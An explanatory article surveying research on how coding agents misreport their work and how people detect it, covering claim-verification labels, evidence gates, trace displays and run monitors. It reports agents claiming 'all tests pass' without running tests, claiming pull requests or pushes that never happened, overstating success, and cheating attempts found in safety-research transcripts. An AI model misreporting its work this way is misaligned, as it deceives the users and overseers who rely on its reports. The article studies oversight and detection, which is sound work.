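The model was probably too lenient, but the task was also hard to score. In an earlier round of hand coding with a middle option, 77% of the verdicts were "partial". The later round had no middle option for these claims, so some of the disagreement may be about how to classify partial cases.

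A few agents clearly reported work that their logs did not show. One reported, "All tests pass," but never ran a test. Its log contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but it had only inspected an existing test run and read some configuration files. A third claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a command that lists unsaved changes.

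Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, provide a better estimate of how common such claims are. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, one per session, and compared each with the trace that preceded it. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was contradicted or not established by the trace. The sampling margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. A missing test did not by itself count against a report.

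The team also studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents conceded after users challenged them, starting from the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues had collected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The code split the set-up commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so no tables were created. The diff would have shown a real edit in a sensible place, so a reader comparing it with the report could easily have accepted both.

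Dealing with a conceded claim took 4.3 further user turns on average and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only the false claims that users noticed, and the effect of the unnoticed ones is unknown.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with its trace, guided by the types of false claim they had found. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93.06% on 419 of the labelled reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the team simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

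FaithDetector appears to be much more reliable than the earlier judge that failed, but the two tests differ. FaithDetector used a newer model and was scored on whole reports, whereas the earlier judge's kappa is for single claims. FaithDetector's guidance also came from the team that wrote the labelling rules. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect a closer match to that team's standard, and a reviewer who applies a different standard would see less benefit.

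### Checking a claim step by step

Fixed rules can check part of a self-report without asking a model for a verdict. The export bug described earlier shows how.

First, the tool extracts a claim that the trace could support or contradict, such as the agent's claim that the export now includes orders from the last day of the month. "The code is cleaner" wouldn't qualify. Next, the tool finds the last edit that could affect the claim, which in the example is the new test the agent added after changing the comparison. It then looks for a verifying action after that edit, because a test that ran earlier tested different code. Finally, it labels the claim.

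| What follows the last relevant edit | Label |
|---|---|
| No check | Unverified |
| A check that fails | Contested |
| A check that passes | Verified |

If the agent edits the comparison again after the tests pass, the label returns to unverified until another check runs.

The export fix is labelled "verified" because the tests ran after the last edit and passed, but it still drops an order placed at 14:05. The label means only that a check ran, so the code can still be wrong. Labelling does help with the agent that only searched its test files, because its claim that all tests pass would be labelled "unverified".

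An unverified claim may still be true. For example, the developer may have run the program in another window, which the agent's trace would not record. The label means that evidence is missing, so a reviewer has reason to check the claim but not to assume the agent did something wrong.

### How often agents hand back unchecked work

Khan and K S (2026), who work at Intel, applied rules of this kind to real work with Soei, a prototype that reads an agent's logs without changing what the agent does. They ran it on 45 sessions, recorded between April and October 2026, in which one of them used GitHub Copilot's agent in Visual Studio Code. The sessions contained 2,336 runs, each lasting from one human prompt to the next, and 893 of those runs edited code.

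Soei counts a run as unverified if the agent edited code and handed back control without any later check. It applies the same rule to each item the agent ticks off on its to-do list, but it doesn't split the self-report into sentences. Checks include running tests, building the program, running the edited script, opening a page in a browser and querying the editor for errors.

The share of code-editing runs classed as unverified depended heavily on what counted as a check. It was 42.1% under the first version of the rules, which missed many informal checks, such as importing an edited file to see whether it loads. It was 25.1% under the fourth version, which recognised more of these. Running the edited code was the most common kind of check found by the fourth version, at 40.3% of the total, while formal tests made up only 4.5%.

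To correct the 25.1% for remaining errors, the first author inspected 30 runs with each label. He agreed with 25 of the 30 unverified labels (83.3%) and 29 of the 30 verified ones (96.7%). Out of 1,000 code-editing runs, Soei would label 251 unverified, and about 209 of those would really be unverified. It would label the other 749 verified, and about 25 of those (3.3%) would be unverified too. Together they make 234:

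0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

The corrected estimate is therefore 23.4%, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The upper bound is high mainly because the verified label covers three-quarters of the runs, and one error in a sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. The inspector also judged his own sessions, using rules he had helped refine, so an outside check would be more useful than a larger sample.

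The result for to-dos was worse. Of 322 items that the agent marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the tick. Khan and K S did not correct this figure for labelling errors. Some of this work may also have been checked later. If an agent ticks off five items and then runs one test, all five to-dos count as unproved even though the run counts as verified. The figure matters most to someone watching the to-do list during the run, because a completed item often means only that the agent has finished editing.

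In these sessions, the developer returned 195 times after more than half an hour of inactivity. A label next to each claim might have helped him decide where to start. Khan and K S propose a trial to test whether such labels reduce false acceptance, but they have not run one.

The study covers only one developer and one agent product, and the work included hardware validation scripts that may call for unusual checks. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a test that fails after the last edit still counts as proof. For the same reason, the prototype can't yet assign the contested label, which would probably be the most useful of the three. It also accepts any recognised check after the last code edit, so an agent could edit a payment routine, confirm that a settings file is valid JSON and receive the same label as one that had tested a payment.

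### Errors in the record behind the label

The labels depend on a correct account of the edits, and Khan and K S found several ways to get this wrong. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 (1.1%) had no record of success. A tool that logs edits when the agent requests them would include these 40, which may never have happened. Soei waits for confirmation before logging an edit. This matters for claim checking because a failed edit can be mistaken for the last change or for a fix.

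A second problem is that tools often load only recent history. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day, so a tool that looks back 24 hours would miss part of them. Six transcripts were larger than 2 MiB, a limit that Khan and K S chose to represent tools that replay only part of a log. They say this limit would lose 48.1% of all the data, but elsewhere they give 48.1% as the six transcripts' full share of the data. If the second description is right, the loss would be smaller, because a tool would still load 2 MiB of each transcript. Either way, the longest sessions lose the most, and a tool can omit an early test or edit but still show the agent's later claim about it.

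Evidence can also be in another session. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one read a file that the other had last written. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. A rule that links sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs. If the first session ended with a false claim about the file, a reviewer of the second would be unlikely to trace the problem by timing alone. Khan and K S matched the sessions by file name, though, so some of the 24 links may be wrong if another program rewrote a file in between.

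Strings that looked like passwords or access keys also appeared in 1,326 log records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these, 208 were strong matches, which involved only five distinct keys. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were human prompts. The rest were split almost evenly between the agent's messages and its tool-call inputs, so an agent can spread a password well beyond where it first appeared.

Soei's own record had no matches because it stores each event's type, time and result, but not its text. The record took up 20% of the space of the original logs. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This reveals later tampering, but it can't correct an event that the tool misclassified. Because the record omits the text, a reviewer who doubts a label has to go back to the original log, which contains the passwords.

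### Passing runs with poor working habits

A passing test is stronger evidence than a check with an unknown result, but the agent may still have worked badly. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs that had passed their tests. The agent, OpenHands, used eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

For each task, the team merged several passing runs into a map of known routes to a solution. Their software labelled every step of a run as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then scored the run from 0 to 100, based partly on how much of a known route the run covered and how orderly it was. The 122 passing runs that scored below 47 were "lucky passes", and these are the 10.7% that AAIF cites.

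Khan and K S cite this figure as the share of passing runs with missing or disordered verification, and as support for their own result, but it measures something broader. Only 57 of the 122 lucky passes had no checking step at all, which is 5.0% of the passing runs. Runs with higher scores may also have lacked a check, so 5.0% is a minimum. Other lucky passes scored low because of trial and error or partial fixes. In 15 of the lucky passes, the agent had found a valid but unusual solution, and leaving these out lowers the rate to 9.4%. The definitions of a check also differ, since AgentLens counts rereading an edited file and Soei's rules do not.

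The 10.7% figure also depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, which Sahoo and colleagues chose using one version of their score and then applied to another. When they rebuilt the maps from different runs, the rate was 8.3%. The rate varied more between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 lucky passes in which the agent made a quick fix and stopped without checking it.

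One case raises doubts about the tests themselves. In a task from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug and never edited the library's source, yet it passed the tests. Either the tests can be passed without a fix, or an edit is missing from the trace. A claim checker that relied on those tests would have confirmed that the bug was fixed, even though the trace contains no fix.

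Work that passes the tests an agent can see may also fail on new cases. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The coding agents could try their work on two example cases per task, and the team then ran the finished product on six others. Products that had scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the new cases. The new cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out, so ordinary projects may not show such a large gap. Still, the agents that built these high-scoring products could have truthfully reported that their checks had passed.

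### Blocking completion until evidence exists

Soei only observes, but some tools don't mark a task as done until the agent supplies evidence. In *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), an agent's claim that work is "tested", "reviewed" or "done" has no effect by itself. A separate program grants each status only if it finds mechanically checkable evidence for the current version of the source files. If the agent edits a tracked file after a test, it must supply new evidence.

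The team tested this gate by injecting faults and counting the trials in which a fault remained even though the visible tests passed, causing hidden tests to fail. This happened in 31 of 1,800 trials when the agent worked in a simple loop with a fixed computing budget, and in 2 of 1,800 with the gate. It happened 14 times in a third setup, which used about as much computing power as the gated one and included a reviewer, but did not make the review a condition for moving on. This suggests that enforcing the review matters more than including a reviewer.

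The gate cut the failure rate from 1.7% to 0.1%, but failures were already rare without it. The experiment also used one family of models and only 24 tasks, so many of the trials repeated the same problems. Huang and colleagues state that "proof" here means evidence the gate accepts, not that the program is correct.

A gate can also block good work. If the tests are unreadable or the environment is damaged, the agent may be able to finish an edit but not check it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends that the agent then save useful changes and end the run by stating that they are unverified. Without that option, the agent may stay stuck or produce whatever evidence will satisfy the gate. *LoopSkill* (2026), which describes another such system, presents the problem as a trade-off between safety and liveness, the ability to keep making progress.

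The export fix would pass a gate that requires a successful test after the last edit. To block the fix, the team would have had to require a run of the export on real orders. Someone who knows how the shop stores its timestamps must therefore decide in advance what evidence each kind of change needs.

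## Displaying a run so that people can find errors

A gate such as Proof-or-Stop blocks work only if the work lacks evidence that someone thought to require. Any other fault goes unnoticed unless a person finds it by looking at the run. Few people will read several hundred entries, so tools display runs in shorter forms, each of which leaves out something different.

### One faulty run in five displays

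The plainest display is a scrolling log, which adds a line or a block of text for every message and tool call. The end of the log for the export fix might look like this:

```
15  read    export/monthly.py
16  edit    export/monthly.py      created_at < "2026-03-31"  ->  created_at <= "2026-03-31"
17  edit    tests/test_export.py   + order(id=7, created_at="2026-03-31")
18  run     test suite             58 passed
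19  report  Orders from the last day of the month now appear in the export.
```

The fault is visible in entry 17, where the agent creates a test order with a date but no time, and in the absence of any entry showing that it ran the export. A log records nearly everything the agent does, but it gives a routine file read as much space as the edit that matters, and it has no line for a step the agent never took.

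Many tools therefore collapse groups of steps under a short summary, which the reader can click to see the steps. Entries 16 to 18 might become "Corrected the date comparison and added a passing test". The reader can now see the missing time only by clicking, and the summary gives no reason to click.

A flowchart or tree shows actions as nodes connected by arrows, with a separate branch for each sub-agent. Here the chart would run from a search to three file reads, an edit, a new test and a successful test run. It leaves out the contents of the edit and the test, so a reader can't see the wrong comparison or the unrealistic order. The missing action is easier to notice, because a reader can see all the nodes at once and ask why none of them runs the export. But someone who isn't already looking for that step will see a sensible sequence with no failures.

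A list of requirements and assumptions follows the user's request instead of the agent's steps:

- ✓ Orders from 31 March appear in the export.
- ✓ The existing tests still pass.
- Assumed: an order's timestamp holds a date but no time.

The last line almost states the fault, and a developer who knows that customers order all day would spot it in seconds. But the line appears only if whoever writes the list, normally a model, detects the agent's assumption, which the agent itself failed to do. Without that line, the list is only two green ticks, which makes it the most misleading of these displays.

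A map of the project shows the parts of the software, such as orders, reports and payments, and highlights those the agent has changed. It shows almost nothing of the run itself. Here only "reports" would be highlighted, which is the part the agent was supposed to change. A reviewer could see from the map that an agent had altered payments while fixing an export, but not that it had written a wrong comparison in the reports code.

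### Three studies of a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several such displays in three studies of 12 people each. Their agent, Magentic-UI, does tasks in a web browser, such as comparing prices or filling a shopping basket. It can run code, but the studies did not use programming tasks, so the results apply to coding agents only by analogy. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

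The team began with Magentic-UI's normal display, which has a plan, a description of each action, collapsible summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might, and could correct the agent or let it try again. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Most often, in six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

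In another task, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. According to the log, the basket held three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. Nine participants found the text, screenshots or plans wordy, repetitive or hard to follow, and one said it was hard to catch up after missing the moment something happened.

For the next study, the team prepared three shorter displays by hand. The *flowchart* showed the main actions and their order. The *citation* display justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The *specification* listed requirements and assumptions. Twelve participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the study of the normal display, judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were right. They could also consult the full trace. Each display had its own three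 tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants did best with the specification, but they also took longest with it. They turned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, so some of its advantage may have come from the trace. Each display was also used for different tasks, and the flowchart may have had the harder ones. After seeing that participants had good grounds for answering "insufficient information" on some tasks, the team decided to count that verdict as correct for those tasks.

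Half of the participants said they had accepted a wrong answer partly because the process looked reasonable. They trusted the agent with the details if it had gone to a suitable website and taken the steps they would have taken. A flowchart shows this kind of outline, and the outline of the export fix has nothing wrong with it. But participants also felt lost when they couldn't see the process. Two of them complained that the specification broke up the context or was hard to fit into their decision.

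The team therefore combined the specification with the full trace in one interface. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the passage and screenshot behind it. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the normal display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

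The results are given as *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the normal display. The spread was about 61.7 seconds, so

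g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65

The new interface saved 41 seconds on the errors that people found, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so there may be no effect. Over all answers, right and wrong, it saved only 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). With 48 verdicts per interface, that is a difference of two verdicts. Participants gave confidence ratings in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and only one breakdown of the verdicts fits the averages that the paper reports:

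| | Normal display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 54% of the errors with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected with the normal display but accepted with the new one.

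The new interface did make people more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). With the normal display, people who wrongly accepted an answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who rightly accepted one, so a team could have used low confidence to decide which answers to check again. That difference disappeared with the new interface. There were only 11 missed errors per interface, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

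The ticks are a plausible cause. The team based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this might have raised confidence. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which people are unlikely to do every day. The researchers point out that this may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

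### Questions about what happened

A flowchart did much better in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool, VibeTrace, extends the open-source coding agent OpenCode. It draws each action as a node with an icon for its type, sizes the node by how long the action took, and colours failed actions red. Clicking a node opens the matching part of the log.

Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real coding session. They saw five of the sessions as VibeTrace charts and five as OpenCode's terminal output, and the team swapped the two sets between groups. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal output. They took 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the terminal output. Both differences are statistically significant.

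This is compatible with the Magentic-UI result because the participants had different tasks. VibeTrace's participants answered questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. The trace contained the answers, and a red node can lead a reader straight to them. Magentic-UI's users instead had to decide whether to accept finished work, and the trace did not always contain what they needed. In the aquarium task, for instance, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and no display of the agent's actions could show where the family lived.

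Asking participants where an error is also tells them that there is one. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids this by showing participants some displays of a model's reasoning with a planted error and others without, and letting them answer "No error" instead of choosing a step. VibeTrace also had an easier baseline to beat, because OpenCode's terminal output is a log, whereas Magentic-UI's normal display already had collapsible summaries and linked screenshots.

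A red node shows that an action failed, but not whether the failure mattered. In a separate trial of VibeTrace with eight experienced users, one user asked the agent to compare two interface techniques and present the comparison as a web page. The chart had three red nodes. One was a web search that had hit a usage limit, after which the agent's later searches worked normally. The other two, an overlong shell command and an invalid tool call, both occurred because the agent had no permission to write files, so it never produced the page. The user worked this out by opening the red nodes and reading the summary at the end. The red nodes gave him an obvious place to start, which he would not have had with the export fix because none of its actions failed.

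Even for questions about what happened, a better display doesn't always help. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool for people who develop coding agents. In these agents, ordinary software called the agent program passes messages between the model and the tools. The tool displays a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent program and the model and the other between the agent program and its tools. A model condenses each message into one sentence and is told to mention only what differs from the previous message. A side panel shows how the code changed during the run.

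Hutter and Pradel divided twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates into two groups with similar experience, apparently not at random. One group used AgentStepper and the other read the raw logs in a text editor. Both had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which the agent had got stuck repeating the same edit. The median scores were nearly the same, at 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs. The questions were open and covered a whole run, which people can search in a text editor. VibeTrace's large advantage may depend on short extracts with a single question about each.

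The two groups differed more when they had to find bugs in the agent program itself, rather than in code that an agent had delivered. The participants knew that each run had failed. For each of two bugs, three of five AgentStepper users found the bug within 12 minutes, compared with one of six people who read the logs. Hutter and Pradel excluded a sixth AgentStepper user who already knew the agents. For each bug taken separately, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AgentStepper's favour about one time in five. Across all the tasks, average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with the logs.

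Besides saving time, a display can reveal errors that someone reading the log could miss. In one of the bugs, an agent called RepairAgent proposed a fix and called a tool to apply it. The tool reported success but changed nothing. The log showed the success message, whereas AgentStepper's side panel showed that the code was the same as before. The panel was useful because it put the tool's report next to separate evidence of the result. The pizza order needed the same comparison, between the log's description of the basket and what was in it. Charts and checklists that only rearrange the agent's account can't reveal this kind of mismatch.

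### Maps for people who don't know the code

A reviewer can follow every step of a run and still not know the software well enough to judge it. To help with this, *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) keeps a map of the project on screen while the developer works with the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the project and divides it into about eight modules at most, named after what they do rather than after their files. Arrows with short labels show how the modules work together. A module blinks while the agent works on it and, after a change, stays highlighted until the developer's next request.

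The team randomly assigned eight developers to use the agent with the map and eight to use the same agent with only the chat. The developers extended Python-Markdown, a library that turns lightly formatted text into web pages, in three 15-minute tasks, each building on the last. They then took a test on how the resulting software worked, with their version of the interface still open.

On the main part of the test, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. The paper compares the groups using *Cliff's delta*, which pairs every developer who had the map with every developer who did not. The delta is the share of pairs in which the map user scored higher minus the share in which the other developer did. It was +0.03, which means that map users scored higher in only two more of the 64 pairs than the other developers did. The 95% interval runs from −0.49 to +0.53, so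 a substantial effect in either direction is possible.

Each group earned 44 points on this part, but the map group got 37 for explaining how components relate and 7 for locating code exactly, while the other group got 27 and 17. Chou and colleagues argue that knowing the relationships is more valuable, because a developer can search for a forgotten location. That is a fair point, but the map users could still see a diagram of the relationships during the test, so they may have read some answers off it without having learned anything. Claude Opus 5 scored the test, and no person independently checked its scoring.

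The clearest difference was in speed. Developers without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for those with the map. Developers with the map may not have had to work out the project again each time. However, the team had not planned this comparison and examined many others, so the result needs repeating. Map users also trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 on a scale from 4 to 20, against 18 for the other group.

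The study can't show whether a map helps people catch faulty work, because all 48 attempts passed their tests. The developers' behaviour gives little reason to expect that it does. The map named changed modules after 19 requests, but developers opened or searched for one of those modules before their next request in only nine cases. All eight map users said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. The tasks encouraged this, because participants could paste the instructions into the chat and watch the tests pass. Map users said that checking the agent's work properly would involve tests that the agent couldn't see, diffs and inspection of the complex parts, none of which the map provides.

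The limit of eight modules also makes the map coarser as a project grows. A highlighted module covers about five files in a project of 40, but about 500 in a project of 4,000, where the highlight is almost no help in deciding where to look. Developers can open a module to see more detail, but then they choose where to look with little help from the map.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Many tools also display the text a model generates while it works through a problem, in full or as a summary. The largest experiment on displaying this text did not involve coding. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting data. One group saw only the model's answer, a second saw the full reasoning before the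 answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning alongside the answer.

People who saw summaries performed no better than people who saw only answers, but they trusted the system significantly more and found it more pleasant to use. Full reasoning was worse than no reasoning when the reasoning came from an open-weight model with particularly wordy output. All the groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. Fernandes and colleagues link this overestimation to how pleasant the reasoning was to read, not to how much people trusted it. This fits a familiar finding in psychology that people mistake ease of reading for understanding.

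Reasoning displays may do less harm in coding than in logic puzzles if developers run the agent's code, since a person solving a puzzle has only the text. But the pattern is the same as with Magentic-UI's new interface, where people felt more confident without catching more errors.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied how people read reasoning with planted errors, again outside coding. People who agreed with the model and trusted it more were also less likely to detect the errors. The direction of cause is unclear, since someone who has noticed an error has good reason to trust the model less. Participants were especially poor at detecting errors of omission. The paper suggests that this may partly be because people often leave a premise unstated in everyday arguments, and listeners supply it themselves. A reader of the export log could likewise assume that an agent which fixed the export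 also ran it.

Fernandes and colleagues propose that interfaces ask for people's own reasoning before showing the model's. In code review, a developer might list what she needs to see to accept the fix before opening the run, such as March's export including an afternoon order from the 31st. She would then compare the run with her list instead of asking herself whether it looks reasonable. This takes a minute or two per change and works only for people who know what to expect.

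### How much detail to show

An overview saves reading time only if it helps the reader choose what to open. Suppose a run has 300 steps, a fault is visible in one of them, and a reviewer has five minutes and needs five seconds per step. If she reads the log from the top, she gets through 60 steps and has a 20% chance of reaching that step. If the tool instead collapses the run into 20 groups of 15 steps, each with a one-line summary, reading the summaries takes 100 seconds and leaves time for 40 steps.

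| What the summaries let her rule out | Steps left to search | Chance of reaching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 13% |
| A third of the groups | 200 | 20% |
| Three-quarters of the groups | 75 | 53% |

If the summaries don't distinguish faulty groups from sound ones, a reviewer would do better to ignore them and read the log. Failed commands usually appear in summaries, so summaries work well for finding faults that make a command fail. A defect that causes no such failure tends to produce the same summary as correct work. Four of the people who used Magentic-UI's normal display looked closer only when something in the output seemed unlikely or wrong. This habit is efficient for catching obvious faults but poorly suited to plausible errors such as the estimated ticket price.

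Visual emphasis has the same weakness. VibeTrace users can filter the chart to find the steps that took the most time or tokens, which helps when an agent is stuck. But in the export fix, the faulty edit adds a single character and would be among the steps that took the least time and the fewest tokens.

Better wording could help without taking much more space. "Added a passing test" is a judgement that the reader can only believe or check by opening the step. "Added a test with one order, dated 31 March, no time" is only a little longer, and it contains the fault. A summary that gives the values an agent used, and leaves out judgements such as "corrected" or "passing", lets the reader check some of the work without opening anything. The 12 developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed before building VibeTrace similarly doubted summaries written by the agent and preferred displays based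 on actions they could observe.

Displays can also show what the agent did not do. Several users of Magentic-UI asked for more help in understanding when and why the agent had failed to find something. One participant ranked the specification first because only it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the flowchart and the citations gave an impression of confidence. For a coding agent, software could use fixed rules like Soei's to fill in part of a list of work not done from the trace. To add the line "Export program: not run", it would need only a record of the commands and a decision that the export program matters for this change, without any judgement from a model.

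The ticks should come from the same rules, so that the agent's claim alone can't turn one green. The export fix passes those rules too, so the reader would still have to rely on the list of assumptions, which is the hardest part to automate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. A model asked to find every assumption behind even a small change could list dozens, such as the time zone, the currency and the order of the columns. The one about timestamps would then be as easy to overlook as entry 17 was in the log.

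## Flagging and ranking runs for human attention

A good display helps only with the runs that reviewers open. A safety team at a company with 10,000 agent runs a week may have time to open a hundred, so it needs a monitor to select them. Some monitors either flag a run or let it pass. Others score every run, and the reviewer starts with the highest score and works down until she runs out of time.

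### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor checks each run against a list of patterns written in advance, such as a command that deletes whole folders or a process that opens a private key. The reviewer sees the name of the rule and the step that matched it, so she can often dismiss a false alarm within a minute. Rules take little compute, so they can be applied to every run. The same rules can trigger an approval prompt while the agent works, but here they only sort finished runs.

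Rules catch only the behavior their writers anticipated. AgentSpy, the system-level recorder, missed four backdoors in its test because no rule covered the settings change that created them. Rules also don't account for what the agent was asked to do. Reading the password file is routine when the task is to rotate passwords but alarming when the task is to fix a spelling mistake.

A rule can also flag a missing step, and Soei's rule for runs handed back without a check would work this way. But it matched 25.1% of the code-editing runs in Khan and K S's sessions, and at that rate 10,000 such runs would produce 2,510 flags. A team would need to narrow the rule with a second condition, perhaps that the edit touched payments or customer data.

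### Statistical measures and action entropy

A statistical monitor compares a run's length, cost, number of failed commands or similar measures with those of earlier runs, so nobody has to list forbidden acts. This works well for agents that fail to stop. In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues describe agents that keep delegating a task to new sub-agents until they hit a limit, and the number of steps alone would make such a run stand out. They also describe agents that stop too early. Those runs are short and cheap, so the monitor may not distinguish them from runs in which the task was easy.

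Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes a less familiar set of measures. The main one, *action entropy*, expresses how evenly an agent spreads its actions over different types. If pᵢ is the share of actions that belong to type i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

with the result in bits. Entropy is zero if every action is of the same type. With four types it can reach at most 2 bits, when all four are equally common.

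Reduced to its main steps, the export fix has eight actions:

| Type of action | Count | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Read a file | 3 | 0.375 | 0.531 |
| Edit | 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Run a command | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Report | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| **Total** | **8** | **1** | **2.156** |

If the agent had also run the export on real orders, it would have taken nine actions, two of them commands, and the entropy would have been 2.20 bits instead of 2.16. That step is the only one that could have exposed the fault, yet it barely changes the entropy. If the tool counted running tests and running the export as different types, the entropy would be 2.42 bits, so the value depends partly on how someone chose to label the actions. The order of the steps has no effect, so an agent that ran the tests before editing the code would also get 2.16.

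Arigbabu calls the measures "descriptive rather than normative". Low entropy may reflect focus or rigidity, and high entropy may reflect useful exploration or indecision. The paper therefore suggests flagging changes, such as when an agent that has always used one search tool for a certain kind of job suddenly uses several. The reviewer sees only that a number has changed and has to open the run to find out why.

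The evidence so far is thin. Arigbabu computed the measures for 72 synthetic runs across four agent designs. The agent that could search had an action entropy of 1.78 bits and succeeded in 72% of its runs, while the one that could also run code had 2.25 bits and succeeded in 61%. The agent that planned before acting had the highest entropy, 2.80 bits, and the highest success rate, 78%. So entropy did not consistently rise or fall with success, which is what one would expect of a measure that only describes runs.

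A second trial compared two versions of an agent that writes study plans, each built with a different software framework. Both had the same entropy, 2.32 bits (log₂ 5), because the shared recording format gave every run the same five steps, once each. Arigbabu acknowledges that the match does not show that the two versions behave alike. Neither trial tested whether a change in entropy identifies faulty runs, so the share of faulty runs that a monitor based on it would catch is unknown.

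### Models that read the trace

A language model can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. It could flag a run in which a developer asked for an explanation and the agent rewrote the code, even if every command was harmless. It would be hard to write a fixed rule for this. An automated code reviewer would have only an unexplained change in the diff, unless it was given the conversation.

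The reviewer typically gets a score, a short explanation and pointers to the relevant steps. The explanation saves time if it is right, but a wrong one gives her a mistaken idea of the run before she starts reading, and she is least likely to open the steps the model left out. Coarse scores also produce ties. If a model rates runs from 1 to 5 and gives 300 of them a 5, a team with time to review 120 needs another way to choose among them.

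Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to check about 1,600 transcripts of agents doing safety research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). The company was "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tended to appear in its reasoning. This is a reason to expect a high catch rate, but to measure the rate, someone would have had to read a sample of the roughly 1,560 unflagged transcripts. Developers report limits to monitoring models' reasoning, and Anthropic says its monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

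### How reviewers' hours set the threshold

When faults are rare, the length of the queue depends mostly on the number of false alarms. In a hypothetical week with 10,000 runs, 50 of them faulty, a monitor that catches 90% of faulty runs would put 45 of them in the queue, along with any of the 9,950 sound runs it flagged by mistake.

| False alarm rate | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Total flags | Precision | Hours at 10 minutes each |
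|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 199 | 244 | 18% | 41 |
| 0.2% | 45 | 20 | 65 | 69% | 11 |

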